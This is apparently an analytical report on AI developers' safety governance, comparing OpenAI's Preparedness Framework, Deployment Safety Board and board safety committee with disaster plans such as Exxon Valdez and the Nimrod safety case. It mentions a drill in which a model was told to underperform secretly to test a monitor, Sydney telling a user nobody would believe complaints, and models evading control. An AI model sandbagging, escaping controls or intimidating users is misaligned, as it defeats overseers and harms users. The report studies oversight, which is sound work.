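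The contribution test is the easiest for an outsider to apply and for a developer to pass, because almost any procedure has a plausible explanation of how it could help, as the mining site's cards did.

### Objections to the tests

The consensus test relies on beliefs, and people can be wrong about what protects them, as the managers in Papua New Guinea were about their cards. PSNet's *Identifying safety practices perceived as low value* (2023) describes a survey of British and Australian healthcare staff. The word "perceived" matters, since a practice that staff consider low in value may still save patients. Provan defines consensus strictly, saying that if not everyone agrees then no one agrees. Taken literally, this would let one impatient group's opinion count against a safeguard that works. An AI researcher who loses hours to an isolated computing environment may believe that it does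 nothing, and be unable to see the escapes it prevents. Disagreement about a safeguard is better treated as a reason to look for evidence of whether it works.

The confidence test is hard to apply to rare disasters. The Ontario researchers could compare two periods with over 100,000 operations each, but nobody can do that with AI catastrophes. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. It has about a 35% chance of getting through ten years without one. If a safeguard halves the yearly risk, that chance rises to about 60%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be less than twice as likely with the safeguard as without it, so it would be only weak evidence that the safeguard works.

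A precaution isn't necessarily clutter just because it has gone a long time without detecting anything. A smoke alarm may detect nothing for ten years, but its owner can test it with smoke. OpenAI ran a similar test when it told Astra to underperform secretly and checked whether a monitor noticed. Such drills let people apply the confidence test to rare events, but only to the kinds of failure that someone has thought to stage.

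The most serious worry is that a company could justify dropping a protection by calling it "clutter". A developer in a hurry to launch has a strong incentive to see its own checks as burdensome. Lingard warns that wrong assumptions about clutter could lead companies to remove measures that protect workers. Lim and colleagues say that nobody has tested what happens when companies remove supposed clutter.

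Provan reports, however, that his group has run experiments with control groups in which crews took more safety precautions during the work and complied better with the remaining rules after clutter was removed. Australian Water Association's *Unlocking increased productivity through safety decluttering* describes a Griffith project at Logan Water, where removing clutter improved productivity, workmanship and how teams communicated about safety. These results are encouraging, but they concern how people worked and talked. The Logan Water project also covered repetitive, routine work, where crews already know the hazards well. Staff testing a new AI model may not know what it can do, so removing a check that looks pointless is riskier.

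Provan advises removing activities as a controlled trial, starting with one that nobody finds helpful and no evidence supports. Queensland Urban Utilities did this with its written hazard checks. It replaced the forms with a conversation, trained people to hold it, and involved the regulator. When an AI developer drops a check, it could say which hazard the check covered and what covers it now. OpenAI's explanation for dropping its "low" and "medium" risk ratings gives readers some reason to think that the change removed no protection.

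## Disaster plans that could not work, and AI safety frameworks

Safety staff can check a hazard card against the site it describes. A plan for a reactor meltdown is harder to check because the people who write and approve it have usually never dealt with one. AI developers face a similar problem when they plan for a model more dangerous than any they have built. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied disaster plans of this kind and called the worst of them "fantasy documents".

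### What makes a plan a fantasy document

A fantasy document is a plan for controlling a disaster that nobody knows how to control. Clarke's examples include plans to collect ten million gallons of oil from the sea and to evacuate Long Island after a nuclear accident. Such a plan can be very detailed. Mauro Guillén's (2001) review of the book describes how the US Postal Service prepared for nuclear war by working out who would replace each manager who was killed and what transport would be left. Members of Congress asked which survivors would be writing letters or paying bills.

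The planners may sincerely believe in their plans. Clarke describes experts who have to believe they can control the uncontrollable and who present their plans as promises they can keep.

Planners with no experience of a disaster gain confidence from experience with one that seems similar. Electricity companies regularly deal with storm damage, so they based their plans for nuclear accidents on plans that had worked in natural disasters. Guillén explains that the two kinds of disaster differ in the details. Moving hundreds of thousands of people takes a long time even if nobody panics, and relief workers may leave their posts to look after their own families. But once planners treat a meltdown as a kind of storm, they can describe something deeply uncertain as an ordinary risk, and then as an acceptable one.

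The plan is mainly meant to reassure outsiders, such as regulators and the public. Guillén stresses that these plans come out of conflicts among companies, regulators, courts, local governments and protest groups, and are more than a trick by powerful managers. If a regulator insists on a plan for something unmanageable, a company that wants to keep operating will probably write one.

Grist (2010) introduced an interview with Clarke after BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico by reporting that he considered most corporate contingency plans fantasy documents. But he does not dismiss all planning. According to Guillén, the book includes several disasters that realistic planning made less severe.

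### The oil spill plan for Prince William Sound

Clarke had investigated one of these plans ten years earlier. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 260,000 barrels of oil. *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (Clarke, 1989) found at least five contingency plans that covered such a spill. The most relevant belonged to Alyeska, which ran the Alaska pipeline for seven oil companies and had accepted responsibility for the immediate response.

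Alyeska's plan had 248 pages, perhaps two thirds of them maps and equipment lists. The company thought the most likely spill was 1,000 barrels. It included a 200,000-barrel scenario only because state regulators insisted, gave it two pages, and called such a spill highly unlikely. The table compares that scenario with Clarke's account of the accident.

| | What Alyeska assumed or planned | What happened |
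|---|---|---|
| Booms (floating barriers) | Booms and skimmers reach the ship within two and a half to five hours. | Crews had unloaded the boom from the only barge that could carry it. Reloading delayed the barge by 10 hours, and nobody had boomed the ship until about 35 hours after the grounding. |
| Dispersant (chemicals that break up oil) | Aircraft spray it, with no time given for a large spill. | Alyeska had 4,000 gallons on hand. An effective response needed nearly 500,000. |
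| Weather | Seas stay under five feet, with winds of five knots. | The water was calm at first, but by the third day winds had reached 70 miles per hour. |
| Coordination | Every agency understands its role and communicates without trouble. | Officials hesitated to make important decisions on their own initiative. |
| Result | Crews recover 65% of the oil, and about 5% stays in the environment. | By the end of the second week, oil had reached almost 1,100 miles of shoreline. |

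Some people in Alaska thought that the plan was sound and that Alyeska and the agencies had carried it out badly. They argued that crews could have contained the oil in the first two days, while the water was calm. One official compared the response to a pilot losing an engine and radioing the airline's chief executive for instructions.

Clarke accepts that there was confusion but thinks the plan would have failed anyway. He doubts that any amount of boom could have held a slick that size. The shortage of dispersant is better evidence, because Alyeska had less than 1% of what it needed, regardless of how anyone behaved that night. The calm water also supports Clarke, because the response failed even in the weather Alyeska had assumed.

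Clarke thinks greed doesn't fully explain such a weak plan, because Alaska's environmental regulator had approved it. He thinks the industry and its regulators shared a habit of filtering out bad news and dwelling on good news, such as 12 years without a catastrophic spill. When a Coast Guard vice-admiral heard about the accident, he said it was impossible because "we have the perfect system".

### The safety case for the Nimrod

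The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod involved a different kind of failure. On September 2, 2006, the aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot air duct. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led a two-year inquiry for the British government and set out his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

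The Nimrod already had a safety case, meant to identify and deal with catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident. BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturer, did the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft did the third, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

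BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the review's executive summary, reproduced as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Some hazards, including the fire hazard from the hot duct, had both labels, so the two percentages cannot be added together.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much it had left open. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. The ministry's team then rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. None of the crews or engineers at the Nimrod's home base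 had helped write the safety case, and few of them knew it existed.

Haddon-Cave blames a general assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. This was another case of borrowed confidence, because much of the 30-year record predated the equipment that probably caused the fire. The aircraft's makers added a hot-air cooling system in about 1979 and permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989. The air force also flew it much harder from the late 1990s.

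Engineers knew how to keep fuel away from a hot pipe, so the Nimrod safety case was not a fantasy document in Clarke's sense. Haddon-Cave concluded that competent work on it would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. AI developers could make either mistake, by promising to contain a model that nobody knows how to contain, or by leaving a fixable fault open and approving the model anyway. Recognising an impossible promise may take an expert, but almost anyone who saw the Nimrod's hazard list could have counted the hazards still open.

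### How a written plan can reduce safety

Guillén complains that Clarke cannot decide whether fantasy documents do harm. In parts of the book they seem to have no effect, because daily work carries on as before. Towards the end, Clarke argues that when organisations believe a good plan is in place, they become less vigilant, miss chances to learn and neglect prevention. Guillén suspects the second view is right.

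The two accidents give him some support. Alyeska once had a group whose only task was to prepare for spills and respond to them. By the time of the accident, its response staff had other main duties, which Clarke attributes to growing confidence in the system. In the Nimrod case, Haddon-Cave found that the handover meetings had lulled the ministry's team and QinetiQ into a false sense of security.

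Haddon-Cave thought military safety cases in general had become dangerous. Many were written to argue that an aircraft was safe, when they should have examined what might make it unsafe. They covered minor hazards in as much detail as catastrophic ones, so readers could easily miss the hazard that mattered. Consultants sometimes padded the documents to justify their invoices. In an earlier speech to the oil industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), he said people had assumed the Nimrod's safety system was good because it was complex, and he warned against taking comfort in consensus. This is a problem for the consensus test in Rae and Provan's work on clutter, because people can easily agree about a report they have not read.

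Whether a bad document reduces safety depends on what would have happened without it. The Nimrod's fuel and hot duct would have been just as close together if nobody had written a safety case, so the document made things worse only if it stopped someone from looking for the danger or acting on it. This could easily have happened. After a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, an engineer who thought specialists had just reviewed every fire hazard would have had less reason to press the matter. But this is a guess about what people would have done.

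Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, which he calls invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", making them much shorter, and giving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role in writing them. The British armed forces still use safety cases, and *MASSC Issue 3*, a military manual, shows how one can expose a gap, using the claim that all aircrew are in practice. The claim fails if the budget doesn't include enough flying hours. If it does, someone still has to show that crews flew them. An Alyeska planner who worked this way would have had to ask how much dispersant was in Alaska. AI safety cases, which OpenAI wants developers to produce, could be useful for the same reason if the people writing them are willing to let a claim fail.

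### Four questions to ask of a plan

The two accidents suggest four questions that a reader can ask before a disaster happens.

**Has anyone rehearsed any part of it?** Clarke notes that nuclear plant operators and airline pilots practise for emergencies in simulators. An unannounced drill in Prince William Sound that March might have revealed that the barge had no boom. A drill is less informative if the organisers choose the conditions. Alyeska assumed lighter winds in its large-spill scenario than in its small one, and a rehearsal in those winds would have revealed little about how the response would work in an Alaskan storm.

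**Do the means exist?** There has to be enough equipment in the right place, and it has to work on a problem of that size. This question is harder than the others to satisfy with good writing alone.

**Does the plan say who acts, and when?** Naming someone in a plan does little good if that person has to wait for permission to act. The oil spill plans for Prince William Sound assigned roles to more than a dozen organisations, yet for several days no major organisation protected the salmon hatchery at Sawmill Bay. Local fishers pooled their money, bought floating boom from as far away as Japan and Europe, and saved the bay themselves.

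**Did a failed test lead to changes in the plan?** The Nimrod's burst duct in 2004 was in effect an unplanned, failed test. The aircraft's safety case was still unfinished at the time, but the ministry's team treated the fire risk as tolerable anyway. A plan with no failures in its history may be excellent, but more likely nobody has tested it hard.

Almost any company can name a person responsible for acting, so naming one is weaker evidence of a workable plan than having a stockpile or revising the plan after a failure.

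### The Critical level in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is much more specific about High models than about Critical ones. For a High model, OpenAI lists safeguards it might use, such as refusals, monitoring and giving access only to trusted users. Staff must choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and set a level it has to reach. For a Critical model, OpenAI gives essentially the same instruction in all three areas of danger, which is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet written that standard and left it to a later update.

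Other developers leave similar gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed twelve companies' frameworks and found that they tended to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them. Most of the companies also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. OpenAI's "halt" is firmer than the wording most of them use.

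The framework does poorly on rehearsal. OpenAI provides for tests of individual safeguards, including tests by outsiders when it thinks a model warrants them, but the main text does not call for anyone to practise a halt. A drill would take fairly little effort. Someone could tell the Safety Advisory Group, without warning, that a model in training has reached the Critical level, then time how long an order to stop the run takes to reach the engineers, who would not need to carry it out.

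A company can stop a training run without inventing anything, which gives a plan to halt development a large advantage over one that needs half a million gallons of missing dispersant. But the model that prompted the halt would still exist. Someone could steal it, or it could take harmful actions itself. As of April 2025, OpenAI had not said what protection against these risks would be enough or named any means of providing it, so readers could not check whether those means existed.

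OpenAI names who acts but is less specific about when. Its advisory group decides when to order a closer look at a model that may be nearing the Critical level, and the framework's main text sets no time limit between the first warning and a halt.

For AI self-improvement, a halt could come very late. One sign of the Critical level is that a model speeds up research enough for OpenAI to make a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls this a "lagging indicator". If the company waited for it, AI research would have been running at about five times its 2024 speed for months before the halt began. OpenAI also gives an earlier sign, an AI agent that is better than human research scientists, but staff would have to recognise such an agent and agree that they had one.

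The framework is also unclear about when a halt can end. Under the table of thresholds, OpenAI can resume once it has "specified" adequate safeguards, which could mean only that it has described them. Elsewhere, the framework says a Critical model needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, which suggests that they have to be in place and working. The second, stricter rule ought to prevail, but a company in a hurry might read the first one literally.

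If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that a safeguard is not working as expected, it commits only to checking the evidence and reviewing whether its safeguards are sufficient. It does not promise to withdraw the model or stop work in the meantime. Its framework does include a log of changes from the previous version. Stelling and colleagues note that without such logs and reasons for the changes, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a weakened commitment.

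OpenAI also allows itself to reduce safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. Before doing so, it has to confirm the release rigorously, judge that reducing safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. These are real limits, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met most of them.

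AI developers may also draw confidence from experience that does not apply. Ordinary computer security protects a system from people, and a plan based on it could fail if the model itself tries to get round the controls. OpenAI at least treats these as separate problems. For a model that may act against its developer's wishes, it lists different claims that would need evidence, such as that the model cannot act without supervision or lacks access to what it would need to cause harm. Stelling and colleagues found that the industry's safeguards against losing control of a model were "vastly underdeveloped", and that companies typically described open research directions instead. A detailed plan for containing such a model would therefore need especially close reading.

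### The case for an incomplete plan

A plan for an unprecedented risk has to start incomplete. In April 2025, OpenAI said that it had no Critical model, so it could not have tested safeguards on one. A detailed list of safeguards would have been partly guesswork. Clarke objects to presenting guesswork as control, and argues that society would be safer if organisations frankly admitted what they cannot control. By writing "halt" where it had no safeguards to offer, OpenAI came closer to such an admission than Alyeska did with its two pages on a large spill.

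OpenAI also avoided the assumption made about the Nimrod, that it was "safe anyway". It wrote that its confidence had so far come partly from its models' limitations, and warned that it was close to building systems for which this would no longer be enough. Stelling and colleagues accept that such gaps may be natural in a young field, and that leaving room for judgement may be practical while the technology is so uncertain.

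An incomplete plan can still commit the company that wrote it. Alyeska's plan covered cleanup after a spill, and tankers kept sailing even though the dispersant wasn't available. Under OpenAI's framework, missing safeguards are a reason to stop development. An outsider who learns that a model is Critical can ask whether OpenAI halted its development and which safeguards it specified before resuming.

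This defence is weaker if the company writes the Critical standard only after it has built a valuable model. By then every week of delay is expensive, and staff may be tempted to set the standard at whatever safeguards they already have. OpenAI's leaders can also reject the advisory group's advice or change the framework. Employees can report violations, but they would struggle to show that the company had broken a standard it had not yet written.

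A developer could reduce this problem without knowing which safeguards will work. It could decide in advance what evidence it will require, such as a month of failed attempts by skilled testers to help the model escape. It could also set an earlier deadline, for example by committing to write the Critical standard for cybersecurity as soon as any model reaches High in that area. OpenAI's only deadline was the arrival of a Critical model, which is hard to predict, and Astra may have reached that level before the update was ready.

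## OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, 2022 to 2024

Before OpenAI published its first safety framework, it had a Deployment Safety Board that reviewed new models. It shared the board with Microsoft, a major investor that was building OpenAI's models into products such as the Bing search engine. Former OpenAI staff and directors have since described occasions when people bypassed the board or misreported its decisions.

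Much of their account comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who helped found the company and now owns a competitor, claimed that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission. Several former insiders testified under oath in May 2026, and the jury rejected his suit later that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jury was deciding Musk's claims about the company's mission, so its verdict does not establish whether OpenAI followed its own review procedure.

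### What the board reviewed

Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) dates the board's processes to 2021. Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment". That wording seems to cover Microsoft putting an OpenAI model into Bing. The review included finding out what the model could do.

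Little has been published about who sat on the board, beyond the fact that both companies took part. Both stood to gain from launches, so the board was not independent. OpenAI had said that the board would "approve decisions to deploy models above a certain capability threshold", but little was published about the threshold either. In August 2024, two members of Congress wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to ask what the threshold was and how the board made its decisions (Warren and Trahan, 2024). Without knowing the threshold, outsiders could not tell whether a particular launch needed the board's approval.

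### The release in India

On November 23, 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. Mollman (2023) reports in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that Gupta warned the chatbot its misbehaviour might be reported, and it replied that nobody would listen to the complaint or believe it. Mollman could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but they resembled what users of the new Bing encountered three months later. Microsoft then said that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature based on "earlier models", which it had begun testing in India in late 2020.

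In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told the New York Times that, according to colleagues, Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India in 2022 without the safety board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop the wider rollout. A Microsoft spokesman denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it.

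The accusation looked weak at the time. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that it was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint and that Microsoft denied it. Microsoft then reversed its denial, according to Warren and Trahan, who cite its "admission" that an early version of GPT-4 was used in India before safety approval. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's team preparing for highly capable AI, testified in May 2026 that Microsoft deployed the model through Bing before the board had evaluated it.

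The release without review is therefore fairly well established, but the claim that the board did nothing afterwards is much less certain because Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him. OpenAI staff may have objected but been unable to stop Microsoft. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of putting the unreleased model into Bing.

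Campbell did not think this model posed a huge risk, but she thought OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", and she wanted "good safety processes in place we know are being followed reliably".

A company can reasonably exempt low-risk models from review if it writes the exemption down beforehand and lets someone other than the product team apply it. Reviewing a nearly harmless model is arguably clutter, like the permits that Provan saw companies demand for every job. But somebody has to decide which models are harmless, and in India that decision seems to have fallen to people who wanted to run the test.

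The reviewers also needed practice. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until November 2023, testified in a video deposition that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry". According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, she described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. This modest improvement suggests that the reviewers were learning, and they could learn little from a model released before they had evaluated it.

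A review might not have caught Sydney's behaviour. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said in 2023 that such problems would be "impossible to discover in the lab". If he was right, a small trial was a sensible way to look for them, provided the results reached the reviewers before the wider launch. By the time of that launch, Gupta's complaint had been on a public forum for more than two months, and an outside observer who read the exchange thought Microsoft's service representative had no idea what was going on.

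### When a launch can go round the review

A safety review is more likely to be substantive if nobody can launch a model without it. The Deployment Safety Board's approval seems to have been required only by a rule, with nothing to stop a team that ignored it. OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's computers, so Microsoft may have been able to release one to users without further help from OpenAI. A developer could close this gap by having its systems block public access to a model until the reviewers have recorded their approval. In Rae and Provan's terms, that would back up administrative safety work with physical safety work.

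Who noticed a bypass and what they did next are better evidence of a review's worth than the bypass alone, since people break good rules as well as bad ones. If Kokotajlo's account is right, the board found out about the India release because users were complaining, and the launch continued. If the board had spotted the release itself and halted it, that would have been better evidence that the review worked than a record with no known bypasses, which may only mean that nobody was checking.

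Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI for a detailed account of every time a product had bypassed safety protocols, and asked under what circumstances, if any, it would allow this. Few developers that neglect their review process would volunteer such an account, so publishing one would be stronger evidence of a substantive process than publishing another description of the procedure. Outsiders would still need a way to check that the account was complete.

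### What Altman said the board had approved

OpenAI's directors depended on Altman for much of what they knew about the joint safety board. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, describes a winter 2022 meeting where he told them the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors about the unapproved test in India. Hagey based this on insider accounts, which carry less weight than testimony under oath.

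A second dispute does rest on sworn testimony. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in a video deposition that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. She called this statement false, according to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026). She had checked with Jason Kwon, the company's general counsel, and found that what Kwon said and what Altman said "were not the same thing", according to *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (Shopifreaks, 2026). Murati was running her own AI company when she testified, which gave her a possible motive to criticise OpenAI, but lying would have put her at risk of a perjury charge.

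The model appears to have been GPT-4 Turbo, which the blogger Zvi names in *OpenAI #12* when discussing Hagey's reporting. Murati testified about what Altman told her, which does not by itself establish that the model was released without review. Musk's lawyer contended that it was, and the Piedmont Exedra reports that he asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume this. Schizer, whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Zvi calls skipping the safety review "not crazy" for this model, but thinks that misreporting the opinion of OpenAI's lawyer was unacceptable.

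*Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) describes Altman rejecting the general charge of dishonesty and rebutting the testimony against his leadership. Two years earlier, after Toner said in an interview that he had given directors inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions", OpenAI said it was disappointed in her for revisiting the issue and pointed to an independent review of the events around his firing (Fortune, 2024). The finding OpenAI quoted was about the board's reasons for firing him, so it does not settle whether the directors had been told the truth.

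Altman may have made an honest mistake about the three enhancements, either by misremembering or by taking a conditional approval as final. The directors would have been just as misinformed, so a written record of approvals matters. A useful record would identify the exact version and features that the reviewers approved, the date, and any conditions, and someone would be able to read it without having to ask the chief executive for it.

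Toner and Murati both found a discrepancy by comparing what Altman said with another source. This is mildly encouraging, since it means the safety board's decisions were definite enough that someone could use them to contradict him. But finding the discrepancies took a director or executive who was willing to check. Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that the directors had little confidence that the information reaching them let them make informed decisions.

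OpenAI's December 2023 framework addressed part of this problem. The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023) reported that a new advisory group would send its safety reports to both executives and directors, and that the directors could reverse the executives' decisions. The directors would therefore not have to rely on a chief executive's summary. Outsiders still do not receive the reports, so they depend on an assessor or a court to compare the company's public statements with its files.

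### Testing GPT-4o in a week

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on May 13, 2024, was the first big test of the new framework. Two months later, the Washington Post cited three anonymous people familiar with the matter who said that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush the tests for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited employees to a launch party before this testing began. One of the three complained that leaders had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch" and said that "we basically failed at the process."

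OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had run extensive internal and external tests and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

The most useful witness is a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests. He also spoke anonymously, and although he was defending the company, he conceded much of what the critics alleged. He said the evaluations had taken place in a single week and the timing was "squeezed". He thought a week was enough to complete them, but added that the team was rethinking its whole approach and had told itself not to do it that way again. Both sides therefore agree that the tests were done in a week, but they disagree about whether the short schedule did any harm.

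The week was less reckless than it sounds, because the team had held dry runs beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* also says that more than 100 outside testers worked with successive versions of GPT-4o for several months before its release. These testers could find many faults, but earlier versions may behave differently from the finished model, which the preparedness team had a week to examine.

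The Safety Advisory Group, which had to read the results and advise leaders, also had little time for analysis, and the representative said his team had warned it of this. This may be the more serious problem, because a company can hire more evaluators to run tests in parallel, but a committee that finds something puzzling in a report needs time to request another test and wait for the result.

### A launch date set before the results

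The party is weak evidence that OpenAI's process lacked substance. Companies usually plan launches ahead, and employees expected GPT-4o to pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of developers with a substantive process fix a launch date before the final safety results, and 98% of other developers do too. Someone who saw a 50% chance that a developer's process was substantive should lower that estimate only to about 48% on learning that it had fixed its date early.

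More importantly, a bad result could apparently still have changed the launch. According to the representative, his team agreed on a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders in April 2024. If the evaluations turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The plan was sensible because it let the company keep its launch date without releasing the model that had caused the alarm. It also made it easier for testers to report a problem, since doing so would not mean cancelling the launch.

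The plan has limits as evidence. The account of it comes from one anonymous person with a reason to defend the process. OpenAI never had to use the plan, so nobody knows whether leaders would have accepted the weaker model with the announcement days away. The plan also depended on the testers recognising a problem within the week, so a subtle problem that needed a month of investigation would probably not have triggered it.

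Held said that OpenAI would allow more time in future. The company could let outsiders check that promise by publishing in each system card the dates when testers received the final model, the advisory group received the test results, and leaders set the launch date.

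## OpenAI's board safety committee and the launches it delayed

Two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it announced a new board committee, the Safety and Security Committee. It now has stronger formal powers over releases than the company's internal Safety Advisory Group, and its chair has testified that the committee has used them to delay models. OpenAI has not published the details needed to judge how much those delays prove.

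### How the committee got its powers

*OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reported that chief executive Sam Altman would lead the committee with three other directors, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Altman was therefore, at first, helping to oversee his own decisions. OpenAI had just dissolved its Superalignment team, and Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, had resigned and accused the company of neglecting safety for "shiny products". The new committee had 90 days to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards and could only make recommendations to the full board.

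In September 2024 the directors reorganised the safety committee as an independent body. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. A board resolution of September 15 gave the committee authority to oversee safety and security practices in model development and deployment. OpenAI has not published the resolution, but the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) quotes part of it.

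That memorandum came out of OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, which moved its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) that the original nonprofit still controls. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to decide whether to object, and each set conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity.

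Under the agreements, the committee stays with the nonprofit, and its chair may not be a director of the company. The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the launch. The California agreement also requires a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On those subjects, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of stockholders.

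Much of this was apparently already in place. California's text describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice" and the power to halt releases as one the committee already had. The bigger change was that someone outside OpenAI could now enforce the arrangement. OpenAI must give California's attorney general the contract and advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. OpenAI would therefore have trouble weakening the committee quietly, though it can revise its safety framework whenever it likes.

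### Who can overrule whom

The Safety Advisory Group only advises OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, so leadership can replace a member who keeps objecting without dismissing anyone. Leadership can also decide without the group, which the Preparedness Framework says cannot "filibuster".

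The board committee is above both. Under the framework, it can demand reports and review leaders' decisions, which the full board can reverse. The 2025 agreements also let the committee itself require changes. By September 2026, OpenAI had still not updated the framework to mention this power, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups that monitors the agreements.

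Leaders need some power to override a review, because advisers can be wrong and someone has to decide. The danger is that an override goes unnoticed. OpenAI promises the committee "visibility into processes", but the framework does not require leaders to notify it each time they reject the advisory group's advice. Employees may ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information, so one of them might notice that the leaders' decision differed from it and report this. A rule that automatically sent Kolter every rejected recommendation, with the leaders' reasons, would be a much stronger safeguard.

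The framework also does not commit OpenAI to publishing how often leaders have overruled the group. A count would help, but a count of zero could mean that the group always persuaded the leaders or that it learned to recommend what they already wanted. OpenAI's instruction to the group to keep its recommendations as "non-disruptive as possible" could encourage it to recommend what leaders want, even if OpenAI only meant to avoid needless delay.

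### What Kolter said under oath

Kolter testified on May 12, 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions, the committee's requests for information or more data before its final review had ended up delaying the model, and that the company had not pushed back.

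The testimony carries some weight because Kolter was under oath and describing his own committee's actions. But he also had a reason to present the committee as active, since OpenAI was a defendant in the case. "Sort of formally" is vague for a request that ought to have left a written record. Leaders may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because the delays caused them little trouble. Postponing a major launch by a month would normally prompt at least some disagreement.

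Nobody outside OpenAI knows which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. The public also doesn't know how many launches the committee reviewed or what changes, if any, OpenAI made to its models as a result.

Even so, the testimony partly rebuts an earlier criticism. When the restructuring went through, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Two requested delays would be such evidence, unless the business was going to wait anyway. Not For Private Gain, which is critical of OpenAI on most other points, rated the company compliant on the committee's power to halt releases because of what Kolter said.

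### How much two delays prove

Suppose a working review would have a one in ten chance of delaying each launch, independently of the others, and an inactive board would delay none. The working review would then have about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of delaying none of 20 launches, while the inactive board would be certain to delay none. A record of 20 launches without a delay is therefore about eight times as likely with an inactive board, and an observer who started out thinking the two equally likely should end up only about 11% confident that the review works.

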